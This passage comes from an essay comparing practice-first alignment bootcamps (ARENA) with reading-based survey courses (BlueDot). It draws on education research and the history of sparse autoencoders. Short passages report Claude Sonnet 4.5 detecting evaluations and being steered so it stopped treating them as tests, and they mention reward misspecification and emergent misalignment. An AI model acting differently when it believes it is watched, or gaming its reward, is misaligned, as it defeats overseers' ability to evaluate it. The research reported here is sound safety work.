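The correlation between ARENA's admissions scores and research judgment is unknown, but suppose it is 0.3 and ARENA admits the top 5 per cent of applicants on its tests and interviews. Those admitted would score about two standard deviations above the average applicant, so their judgment should be about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. The typical participant would then have better judgment than about 73 per cent of applicants before the course began. If the correlation is close to zero, as it was between MATS's coding test and mentors'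 ratings, most of this advantage disappears.

Participants also choose their own programme, and someone who can spend five weeks in London differs in many ways from someone who reads for five hours a week after work. Only one of the 27 people who started ARENA's eighth run left, whereas half of BlueDot's June 2024 participants never submitted a project. Comparing ARENA's graduates with the people who finished a BlueDot project would favour BlueDot, because it would leave out the least persistent half of BlueDot's participants.

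The courses differ in cost as well as hours. O'Rourke and McDougall called their 2023 run "quite expensive" without giving a figure, and ARENA's costs include accommodation, food and desks in London. In 2024, BlueDot spent about £228 on advertising for each applicant it accepted through LinkedIn and £345 for each it accepted through Twitter. Those figures exclude staff and facilitators, so they cannot be compared with a bootcamp's full cost.

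None of these evaluations has a control group of similar people who took no course. Participants whose interpretability scores rise from 3.7 to 6.4 have almost certainly learned some interpretability. But when someone's research taste goes from "poor" to "okay" over several months, it is much less clear that the course caused the change, since they may also have spent those months reading, arguing online and working on other things.

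### How to run a fair trial

A trial could avoid most of these problems by assigning people to courses at random:

1. Recruit one group of applicants who would accept a place on either course. Assign a third of them to a practice-first bootcamp, a third to a survey course and a third to a waiting list.
2. Give both courses the same number of hours, say 100, with the same pay, building and ratio of staff to participants. Participants should eat lunch separately, because so much informal teaching happens there.
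3. Before and after the course, give everyone descriptions of flawed experiments and see how many flaws they find. This measures tactical judgment.
4. At the end, show everyone pairs of real research proposals that other people are about to carry out, with names and institutions removed. Participants choose the more promising proposal in each pair and say what result would change their mind.
5. Two or three years later, have a panel from several agendas compare the finished projects in each pair, without seeing the participants' choices. Score participants only on pairs where the panel largely agrees.
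6. Count everyone who was assigned to a course, including those who dropped out.

The people on the waiting list show how much scores improve without any course. Participants would have to take the tests under supervision, because in MATS's research-taste test, the 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the average for the top grade.

The trial would need more people than one bootcamp usually takes. If each participant judges 45 pairs of proposals, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and differences in real ability of about 5 points would raise that to about 9. If participants from one course pick the better proposal 55 per cent of the time and those from the other 60 per cent, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 50 people in each group, nearly twice the size of ARENA's eighth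 run. With 26 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 7 points to be detected as often. At the nine minutes per pair that Wen and colleagues' experts took, each participant would need almost seven hours to judge all 45 pairs.

The choice of proposals matters as much as the number of people. If the bootcamp teaches interpretability and interpretability happens to have two good years, its graduates could score well by favouring what they know. The proposals should therefore come from many agendas, and the organisers should report one score for pairs from the same agenda, where favouring that agenda does not help, and another for pairs from different agendas. The second score is closer to the choice a newcomer faces but depends more on what happened to succeed in those years.

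A trial with equal hours for both courses would show which method teaches more per hour. But a newcomer deciding between ARENA and BlueDot also needs to know whether the bootcamp's extra hours are worthwhile, which the organisers could test in a second trial with both courses at their normal length.

Finding participants should be possible. ARENA turned away more than 500 people from its eighth run, and BlueDot already teaches its course in an intensive six-day version. ARENA could fill some of its places by lottery among applicants who pass its tests and offer the rest a place at BlueDot. Participants would take the proposal test only once, at the end of their course, so taking the other course later would not affect the results.

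## What education research finds about doing, reading and their order

Nobody has run a trial like this on alignment courses, but education researchers have run smaller ones in physics, statistics and medicine, and have analysed the records of thousands of online students. These studies nearly always tested people on material with known answers, so their findings apply fairly well to learning why a PPO agent fails to improve, but much less well to learning whether scalable oversight deserves years of someone's career.

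### Doing, reading and watching

In 2013, 27,720 people joined a free twelve-week online introduction to psychology. They could watch lectures, read text, or do interactive exercises that gave hints and explained their mistakes. *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2015) compared how much students did of each with how well they scored. The comparison covers the 939 people who had registered for the exercises and took the final exam.

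Students who did one standard deviation more exercises than average scored about 0.44 standard deviations higher on the weekly quizzes, after the researchers adjusted for what students knew at the start. The same increase in reading or watching was associated with scores only about 0.065 standard deviations higher. Koedinger and colleagues later called this the doer effect. Students spent less time on the exercises (21.6 hours) than on reading (25.0 hours), so longer hours don't explain the difference.

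This comparison leaves out one benefit of reading. In the researchers' statistical model, reading more also led students to do more exercises (a coefficient of 0.39) and watch more lectures (0.12). Adding these indirect effects to the direct one gives reading a total effect on quiz scores of:

0.065 + (0.39 × 0.44) + (0.12 × 0.065) ≈ 0.24

That is more than half the effect of doing exercises. The exercises were on the same pages as the text, so some students may have come across them while reading.

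Practice also appears to matter less on the final exam than on the quizzes. The makers of the exercises wrote the quiz questions, but the professor wrote the exam separately. The table shows how often three types of student finished in the top or bottom quarter.

| | Top quarter, quizzes | Top quarter, exam | Bottom quarter, exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a lot, did few exercises | 5% | 15% | 38% |
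| Did many exercises, watched little | 42% | 16% | 13% |
| Did a lot of both | 52% | 31% | 0% |

If study habits made no difference, every figure would be about 25 per cent. Students who did many exercises but watched few lectures seldom did badly on the exam, though they were no more likely to excel than students who mostly watched lectures. The exam may have included topics that only the lectures covered. Bootcamp graduates are similarly less prepared to judge any research agenda that their exercises left out.

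Keen students may do more exercises and also score better for other reasons. Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *Is the doer effect a causal relationship?*, tested this by comparing different units of the same course. If keenness were the whole explanation, then, for example, a student's exercises on memory should predict their score on personality about as well as their exercises on personality did. Instead, exercises predicted learning best within their own unit. Across four courses with more than 12,500 students, doing exercises had about six times the effect of reading. Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised experiment would be the most rigorous test.

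In these courses, "doing" mostly meant answering short questions, which is closer to taking a self-test than to writing a transformer. By that definition, a participant in a survey course who explains AI safety via debate to a partner from memory is also doing. The doer effect is a reason to practise the skill one wants to learn, but neither kind of course gives much practice at choosing between research agendas.

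Two randomised experiments compared practice with lectures. In the first, from *Students Can Learn More Efficiently When Lectures Are Replaced with Practice* by Asher, Sana and colleagues, 132 adults took a test on averages. Beforehand, some watched an 11-minute video lecture, some answered 20 questions and saw the right answer after each, some did both and some did neither. Practice alone raised test scores by 19 percentage points compared with doing neither. People who only practised scored 5 points above those who only watched and 8 points below those who did both, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

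In the second experiment, 338 undergraduates learned the basics of regression from either a video or practice problems. The two groups scored about the same on a test that mostly asked them to apply what they had learned. The practice group took 6.7 minutes to learn the material and the video group took 15.1 minutes. *Practice with feedback versus lecture* (2025), a later article by the same team on three experiments, gives a more cautious estimate that people learned at least 15 per cent faster from practice.

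The undergraduates who began with little confidence in mathematics were less interested in statistics after practising than after watching the video, while confident students were more interested. ARENA's coding test probably screens out most people who would react this way to code. But a newcomer working through ARENA's notebooks without a partner or teaching assistant could easily decide too early that the field is not for them.

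The best-known evidence for active teaching does not help much in choosing between the two kinds of alignment course. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies of university courses. Students in active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests, enough to move an average student to the 68th percentile of a lecture class. About 22 per cent of them failed, compared with 34 per cent of students in lecture courses. But Freeman and colleagues counted both activities and discussion as active learning and compared them with a teacher talking continuously, so ARENA and BlueDot's course would both count as active. The result is a good reason to prefer either course to a series of recorded lectures.

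Freeman's average may also be too high. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found serious weaknesses in most studies of active learning, such as comparing one year's class with the previous year's. In the paper's own randomised trial, 146 medical students had one lesson as a lecture and another in which small teams discussed the same kind of cases. Teamwork raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a little over half of Freeman's average. Almost all the benefit went to students whose earlier grades were in the lower half. But the average gain was 0.51 in the 16 studies in Freeman's collection that used random assignment or a crossover design, so poor design does not explain the whole effect.

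### Why beginners need guidance

Beginners learn much less from practice when they have to work everything out for themselves. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue that half a century of experiments has consistently favoured teaching with strong guidance. They explain this by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. Experts recognise familiar patterns and have attention to spare, while beginners may use all of theirs searching for the next step and remember little of what they found.

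A writer in Communications of the ACM found this unintuitive because it seemed obvious that people learn to program by programming. The writer still accepted that the evidence was strong and that computing teachers should question their methods.

If someone who has never trained an agent tries to balance the CartPole pole with PPO, starting from the original paper, they have to interpret the equations, learn PyTorch, choose a dozen settings and decide whether a flat reward curve means a bug, all at once. In a bootcamp exercise, instructors have already written most of the program. The learner fills in one function, such as the one that estimates advantages, then runs a test on it and can ask for a hint. They still do the part they came to learn, and they can give it their full attention.

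Supplied, tested exercises are guided practice, so Kirschner and colleagues' argument supports them and counts against having a beginner replicate a paper alone. It is consistent with Shlegeris's reason for starting with small pieces.

Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied in 2007 that Kirschner and colleagues had treated problem-based and inquiry teaching as unguided, although good versions of both give students a lot of guidance. Teachers break up the problem, ask pointed questions and give short explanations when students need them. On this view, researchers should ask how much help learners need, and what kind. In one well-defined form of guided inquiry, students work through structured problems in teams. A meta-analysis of it, *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, found that test scores averaged 0.29 standard deviations higher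 than with lectures, and that failure rates fell by about as much as Freeman and colleagues had found.

Guidance can also leave learners with too little to work out themselves. In ARENA's 2023 run, the RLHF exercises relied on existing software libraries that hid the details. Participants who had come to learn RLHF felt they had learned only a little and would have preferred to build more of it from first principles. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to have later groups implement more from scratch.

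Learners also eventually have to work without guidance. Koedinger and colleagues describe a usual sequence in which learners study examples, try the task with feedback and help, and then get less help as they improve. ARENA withdraws most of its help at once, when participants move from weeks of set exercises to a capstone. A more gradual course might first have participants decide what to measure when they patch a model. The next exercise could give them a finished experiment with a hidden confound to find. Participants would choose their own question only after these exercises.

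Participants in discussion courses need guidance too, since newcomers may not recognise one another's mistakes. In Boedeker and colleagues' trial, teams discussed each question for a minute or two before an instructor explained the answer. Nobody can supply the right answer about which agenda to back, but a facilitator could show how an experienced researcher works through one case. For example, the researcher could take an abandoned agenda, describe what made it look promising at the time, and identify the first result that should have worried its supporters.

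People learning from mistakes also have to decide how long to spend on each one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* describes an eight-minute Python lesson with automatic feedback. People who had to write down what went wrong after each problem learned no more, and sometimes less, than people who went straight to the next problem. The researchers think the writing took time away from practice. That result is little reason to drop the hour of reflection that Nanda recommends after each small project, because an hour is only 2.5 per cent of a five-day project of about 40 hours, and the next project to learn from is days away.

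### Feeling that one has learned

Learners can be badly wrong about which teaching helped them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 149 physics students at Harvard, in two classes near the end of term. The first class covered static equilibrium and the second covered fluids. Half the students, chosen at random, had an active class followed by a lecture, and the other half had the lecture first. Everyone got the same handouts and solutions. In the lectures, an instructor solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor explained it.

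Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after lectures, but they rated the class and how much they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Students can also easily mistake following an argument in a clear lecture for being able to produce it themselves.

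Other students show a similar pattern. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. In Asher and colleagues' experiment on averages, only 12 per cent of participants thought practice alone was the best preparation for a test, and 70 per cent wanted a lecture as well.

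Self-ratings can't be adjusted by assuming that bootcamp participants always underestimate their learning and readers always overestimate theirs. Boedeker and colleagues used nearly the same survey as the physics study and found the opposite, with medical students feeling they had learned more from teamwork than from the lecture, again by 0.56 standard deviations. These students had already spent a year in a school that used team-based classes, while the physics students faced a sudden change in week 12. Familiarity with the method may explain the difference, although the studies also differed in subject and in how long students struggled with each problem.

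Comparing exit surveys from ARENA and BlueDot could mislead in either direction. Someone who has followed a well-written week on interpretability may feel more competent than someone who spent the week fixing array errors, or the second person may be so pleased with a working transformer that they overrate everything else they know. Tests avoid this problem. Deslauriers and Boedeker both had people who had not seen the lesson materials write the questions, using only a list of what students should learn. Alignment courses could do the same with little extra work.

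### Courses in which students do real research

In a course-based research programme, a whole undergraduate class works on an unanswered question, such as what viruses live in the local soil. This is much closer to alignment research than a psychology quiz is. But evaluations of such courses have often relied on what students say about their own skills, confidence and plans to stay in science, which doesn't measure research judgment.

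Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, studied a narrower question with a stronger design. They randomly assigned psychology tutorial groups to one of two workshops. In one, students took part in a computer-based experiment and analysed their own class's data. In the other, students heard about the experiment and ran the same analyses on a ready-made dataset. Students who had produced the data did better on knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied with the workshop.

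Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, and whole groups went to one workshop or the other, so a single good tutor could have affected the result. The study gives some support to the idea that people understand an analysis better when they know how the data came about. It cannot show whether producing data improves research judgment, because the teachers had already chosen the question and the experiment in both workshops.

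An older experiment tested something closer to research judgment. In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Schwartz and Bransford taught students about human memory and later asked them to predict the results of an experiment they had not seen. One group looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments, then heard a lecture explaining the theory. A second group read and summarised a text about the same experiments, then heard the same lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture.

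The students who analysed the data and then heard the lecture made better predictions than those who only practised or who had the theory explained twice. Predicting a result is part of tactical judgment, but these students were learning a settled theory, and the test had right answers because the theory was good. In alignment, a lecturer can explain an agenda's theory just as clearly when the theory is wrong.

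### Trying a problem before the explanation

Schwartz and Bransford thought that working on the data had prepared students to learn from the lecture. Students who have tried to explain why people misremember a story in a particular way have noticed details that the theory will account for, while students who hear the theory first may find it so natural that they don't see what it rules out.

Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled studies that compared solving problems before instruction with the usual order, in which instruction comes first. On average, students who tried the problems first understood the concepts better and applied them better to new problems. The advantage was larger when teachers had designed the lesson carefully, for example by choosing a problem that students could attempt in several ways and then building the explanation on their failed attempts.

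Deslauriers and colleagues' result is also partly about order, because students in both classes saw every solution and the main difference was whether they had tried the problem first. Answering questions before a lesson can help even without immediate feedback. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Toftness in which students who answered short questions before a recorded history lecture scored one standard deviation higher on a later test than students who only watched it.

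These findings can be reconciled with the view of Kirschner and colleagues that teachers should explain things fully to beginners, because in the studies that favour trying first, a full explanation follows the attempt, often within the same lesson. Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) object to leaving beginners to discover the main ideas with little or partial guidance. That objection applies to a beginner who spends three weeks alone failing to find the flaw in an experiment, but much less to one who tries for twenty minutes and then gets a clear account of the flaw.

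### Bootcamp first or survey first

For someone who plans to take both the ARENA bootcamp and BlueDot's survey course, the research on order seems to favour ARENA first, because they would try things before reading about them. But trying first helps only if the later reading explains something the learner struggled with.

Someone who finishes ARENA has patched attention heads in GPT-2 Small and may have seen backup heads take over when they disabled the main ones. They might then read an essay for BlueDot's interpretability unit that argues mechanistic explanations leave out much of what a model does. Because they have already met the difficulty it describes in general terms, they should remember the essay better and find more gaps in it than someone who has never patched a model. The same should hold for readings on RLHF and evaluations. But ARENA has no exercise on how people might lose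 influence to systems that work as intended, so five weeks of coding should give them little advantage when they read about that.

When the survey comes first, participants mostly start with explanations. The experiments suggest that they will follow these easily, feel that they understand them, and miss distinctions that practice would have taught them to notice. But parts of a survey course also give participants problems to work on. A participant in Ngo's course who designed an experiment on training against a probe has already guessed what the model will do. If they run it at a bootcamp a few months later, the result will mean more to them than to someone who had never thought about the question. Participants who take the survey first should also know why an exercise matters and have more ideas for their capstone.

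Researchers could test the effect of order by asking graduates of both sequences to predict the result of a new interpretability experiment from its set-up. The bootcamp-first group should do somewhat better, because its members read the explanations after encountering the difficulties. The order should make little difference if researchers instead ask both groups to compare two agendas that ARENA doesn't teach.

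These predictions are uncertain. In the experiments, the explanation usually came minutes or days after the problem, whereas someone taking the courses in sequence might read about RLHF two months after implementing it, when they will have forgotten some of what confused them. Both groups also end up taking both courses, which probably matters more than the order. The bootcamp takes eight times as long as the survey, so someone unsure about the field has a practical reason to start with the survey, whatever the research on order suggests.

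Newcomers can get the benefit of trying first on strategic questions without spending five weeks on code, as long as they attempt a problem before reading the field's answers to it. Before a week on scalable oversight, for example, a facilitator could describe a company whose staff can no longer tell whether the long programs its model writes contain hidden flaws, then give participants half an hour to plan how the staff should supervise the model. Most plans will have an obvious weakness, such as relying on a second model that might share the first one's mistakes. When participants then read about debate, they know which difficulty it has to overcome and can ask whether it does. This exercise applies the finding on order to the kind of decision survey courses cover, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

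### Reading alongside the code

ARENA's organisers considered a third arrangement, in which participants would read about a research agenda in the same week that they implemented its methods. The 2023 run had reading groups and talks, but the discussions were less structured than the organisers wanted and not clearly linked to the exercises. For the next run, O'Rourke and McDougall therefore chose readings to match each week's coding.

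Their example was the RLHF week, when participants would also discuss two related topics:

- Reward misspecification means giving a system a reward that fails to capture what its designers want. A participant who has trained a language model to please a reward model may have watched it find answers that score well and read badly. The reading explains why this happens and why it could get worse in more capable systems.
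- Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, is a proposal for supervising tasks that are too hard for one person to judge. A person splits a hard task into parts and gets help with them from copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the combined result, then repeat the process with the new model as the helper. Participants who have just built a method that depends on human ratings can see which part of it IDA tries to replace.

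Pairing coding with reading shortens the wait between the problem and the explanation from weeks to hours. This fits the research on order better than taking separate courses in either order, and it would fit best if participants coded during the day and read in the evening. Pairing also makes the reading easier to check. Someone who reads that a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour can remove the penalty the next morning and see what changes. O'Rourke and McDougall's report describes a plan for pairing, so it has no results.

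A few hours of reading a week would take little time from a full-time course. But no coding week matches a reading on governance or the theory of agents, so students would need a different kind of problem before that reading, such as the case about the company's unreadable programs.

Survey courses could use the same idea. In BlueDot's 2024 session on interpretability, participants discussed dictionary learning before they browsed the features it had found. They could instead start by looking at the sentences that most strongly activate an unlabelled feature, write down what they think it detects, and predict how it will respond to ten new sentences. Some of their labels would fail, so they would already have a question in mind when they read about how researchers test such labels. The exercise would take perhaps twenty minutes and require no programming.

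## How a syllabus tilts beginners towards some agendas

Courses favour agendas with tools that a beginner can use in an afternoon or an introduction they can read in an hour. Labelling a feature or removing a penalty, for example, makes a good exercise because somebody has already built the tools. Participants may then assume that the agendas they practised or read about are the ones that matter.

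### Eight days out of 24

O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged this problem after ARENA's 2023 run. The course had 24 taught days: five on fundamentals, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on large training runs. The eight days on transformers and interpretability included building a transformer, which is useful for almost any research on language models. But most of the other sixteen days covered general machine-learning engineering, so interpretability still took up much of the time spent on alignment itself.

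The organisers had good reasons to focus on interpretability. Participants get quick feedback, need little prior knowledge or computing power, meet many of the hardest parts of current alignment research, and find plenty of open problems afterwards. But someone who has just spent eight enjoyable days on it could easily mistake these reasons to expect good exercises for reasons to expect that interpretability will make AI safe.

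O'Rourke and McDougall thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. That popularity can in turn lead to more teaching material. They based much of the interpretability chapter on material that Nanda had already made public. Participants gave the chapter a median score of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for large training runs. The organisers thought one reason was that fewer people had tested the later chapters. More than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the course online, and another training programme, ML4Good, had asked to use parts of the course. Some of these people will probably write their own tutorials, many of them about interpretability.

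Three of the four capstones that the organisers singled out as impressive also looked inside models. One tried to find where a maze-solving network had gone wrong in learning its goal. The organisers' selection doesn't show what most participants chose. Some participants left more interested in governance, so a syllabus doesn't fully determine which work appeals to them.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

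Interpretability is a useful test case because its researchers have changed their minds about one of its main methods. When enthusiasm was high, the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". The Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to understand them better.

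A sparse autoencoder takes x, the list of numbers that make up a model's activity at one point, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activity from those features. A common design trains the autoencoder to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and a larger λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. A team can spend months lowering this number without learning whether the features mean anything. A position on a map, for instance, can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west. Both descriptions give the exact position, but only the first matches streets that run north and east. The penalty on feature strengths is supposed to favour the description that matches how the model works, but it may not succeed.

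*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

The more influential tests measured whether the features were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda and ARENA's founder Callum McDougall, tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts unlike those their detectors had trained on. They compared linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's activity directly, with classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, in the hope that these would pick up on the idea of harm rather than accidents of wording. The probes did better and needed much less computation, and the team shifted away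 from basic research on sparse autoencoders. Attempts at other practical tasks, such as making a model forget particular knowledge, had also failed.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that the autoencoders at first looked good at detecting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results.

These results don't rule out every use of sparse autoencoders. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that they are still good for suggesting explanations a researcher had not thought of, but that simpler methods beat them when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Some critics also thought that researchers had chosen the wrong tests, in which interpretability had no realistic chance of beating other methods.

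Nanda's example of useful work was Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly, but it could detect when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This didn't require a list of features or a circuit. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, and the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

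The same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well. Researchers would check their progress on a proxy task, something measurable on current models that stands in for their eventual goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and designing new ones only when those fail. It gives open-ended exploration about two weeks before looking for a task that could show whether the findings are useful.

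### Did the people who built the methods see the limits first?

The researchers who measured these limits had all worked with the methods themselves, since comparing a sparse autoencoder with a probe requires being able to run both. But they still overrated the methods they had built. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve its reconstruction scores. He learned more once the team started asking what it could do with the technique.

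The main researchers on the probing study, whom Nanda was mentoring through MATS, had a similar experience. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results "initially tricked" them several times. Whenever they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare against, the improvement disappeared. They found this discouraging because they had wanted the autoencoders to perform better.

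So hands-on work was necessary but not enough, and these researchers changed their minds because of a fair comparison. A bootcamp participant who implements a sparse autoencoder and finds a few convincing features has got about as far as Nanda's team had in early 2024. With another hour to train a linear probe for the same job and test both on unfamiliar prompts, the participant could find the problem themselves. They would also practise looking for a simpler method that might make theirs unnecessary, which is useful in any agenda.

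Survey courses had given readers reasons to doubt interpretability research, including Ngo's questions about circuits and an essay disputing nearly all of the field's supposed benefits. A reader persuaded by that essay might well have expected less of sparse autoencoders than the people training them did. But the same general doubt could have led that reader to dismiss the simple subtraction that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers can be right that an agenda is oversold and still not know which of its methods will fail, or at which tasks.

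This is weak evidence about courses. It comes mostly from the recollections of a few highly skilled researchers, and there is no record of what comparable readers expected at the time. A better test would have been to ask graduates of both kinds of course, in early 2024, how likely sparse autoencoders were to beat linear probes at spotting harmful prompts in new settings. Course organizers could now collect similar forecasts about current methods and score them a year or two later.

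### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks the whole field has this kind of tilt. In his December 2024 post-mortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people would check has been tampered with. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. His results are visible to anyone, even though nobody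 can easily measure whether his work makes advanced AI safer. If this happens many times over, most of the field ends up on easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, and Wentworth accepts that they might be.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose 100 newcomers start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, and each year 80 per cent of the first group carry on but only 40 per cent of the second. After three years, 51 people remain on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one. To finish with equal numbers, eight times as many newcomers would have to start on the hard problem. A bootcamp that cut interpretability from a third of its timetable to a quarter would hardly change this outcome.

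Courses could also strengthen the selection. Alice at least got to try the hard problem, but nobody can write an exercise with hints and a worked solution for a problem on which no one has made progress. Wentworth adds that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and justify this afterwards. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that the hard parts of alignment require, above all, a willingness to stay confused, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. Bootcamp participants get little practice at staying confused, because they can call a teaching assistant as soon as they are stuck.

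Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He thinks that effective altruism clubs at universities bring in fairly typical science undergraduates, who don't know enough to see how to approach the hard problems, and that the field should recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc. He has tried training people instead and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. If he is right, neither a five-week bootcamp nor a 30-hour reading course will help much. A later reviewer objected that he had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS participants. By his own admission, his account of why people avoid hard problems is also speculation about what other people are thinking.

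The best reply is that it may be hard to tell in advance which easy work will lead to progress. Leo Gao, another researcher, compared the situation to the history of language models. For years, specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the real problem of understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale. The dismissed work turned out to be a large part of the answer. Gao thought interpretability might prove similarly important, or might equally be a dead end.

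Wentworth replied that people can often see that a piece of work won't help, for example because it will stop being relevant once other parts of the problem change. But he largely agreed about interpretability. He thought most interpretability work was bad, but that it could plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His argument is therefore less of a criticism of ARENA's 2023 syllabus than it first appears, because he thinks better of interpretability, which took up so much of the timetable, than of most other agendas.

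Gao seems right in the reply that it is hard to predict which research will matter, but that doesn't justify letting ease of teaching decide what beginners try. If nobody knows which agenda will succeed, newcomers should probably spread out more than a single syllabus encourages. Another commenter had already warned that too many junior researchers were doing interpretability. A physics doctoral student who wanted to contribute to alignment said their only lead was to look for something interesting at MATS and apply, which they thought sounded like a good way to end up working under the streetlight.

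### One reading list for thousands of people

A survey course can cover agendas that have no exercises, so it ought to reduce this bias. But because it is presented as an overview of the field, participants may take an omission to mean that experts don't consider the missing agenda serious. Bootcamp participants are less likely to make this inference, since they are unlikely to mistake four weeks of coding for an overview. A mistaken view of an agenda in a reading list can also reach everyone who takes the course, whereas a mentor can pass one on to only a few students a year.

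Putting an unpopular view on the optional list does little to balance a syllabus. In BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, most participants read little beyond the core readings. Jones, who worked on the course's readings, found that optional items rarely had more than 20 readers, though some participants may have read items without marking them as done.

Core readings have to be short and clear, which favours agendas that somebody has already explained well. Jones could not find a good introduction to scalable oversight, so BlueDot wrote its own. Participants liked it, and it let the course give scalable oversight a proper session. But everyone in that round learned the subject from one summary, including any mistakes in it.

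The discussion questions can also tilt beginners towards an agenda. Jones thought that asking how participants could improve a proposal led to more productive discussions than asking whether it would be useful. That may well be true, and thinking of improvements is good practice. But participants who work on improving a proposal have already accepted that it is worth improving, and newcomers choosing an agenda most need to ask whether it is.

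Reading lists have become more balanced in some ways and less in others. They are more balanced on interpretability because later courses assign critics' essays instead of leaving participants to think of most objections themselves. BlueDot also drew on expert interviews for its 2025 redesign, which should make its courses depend less on one person's taste.

By contrast, the mathematical theory of agents has lost space. It shared a week with governance and careers in Ngo's late 2022 course and has no unit of its own in BlueDot's 2026 course. One reasonable ground for giving it less time is that it has produced few testable results. But a commenter on Wentworth's post explained the theory's decline differently, saying that many people concluded every approach of this kind was hopeless when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered the work, more or less declared defeat.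 The commenter thought that the institute had made mistakes, such as paying too little attention to earlier research, and that any serious attempt at alignment still needs the theory's broad goals. Someone who took only the 2026 course might never learn of this disagreement.

BlueDot could address much of this tilt by adding a page that lists the agendas it left out, explains why it omitted each one, and gives a supporter of each a paragraph to reply. Participants would still spend their time on the core readings, but they would know that BlueDot had chosen those agendas over others.

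### ARENA's wider syllabus

By 2026, interpretability took up one of ARENA's four taught weeks, down from a third of the taught time. After its January run, ARENA completed what it called its biggest expansion of material yet. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Another covers investigator agents, which are AI systems that look for problems in other models. The expansion also added exercises on linear probes and a chapter on pragmatic interpretability.

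The new chapter contains five to ten days of work, but the next run, in May and June, had no separate week for it. Participants liked the exercises but found some sets too long for a day. They presumably did only part of the chapter, so what they studied broadened less than the syllabus did.

ARENA had changed direction within months of Google DeepMind's announcement because some of the same people were involved. McDougall had helped produce the negative results on sparse autoencoders, and all three guest speakers in January's interpretability week came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Participants benefit when the person writing an exercise has seen a method fail. But if the team's new approach is also mistaken, ARENA will probably teach it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries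 will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The new exercises mostly involve experiments on existing models, so a newcomer who agrees with this commenter will find little to try at ARENA.

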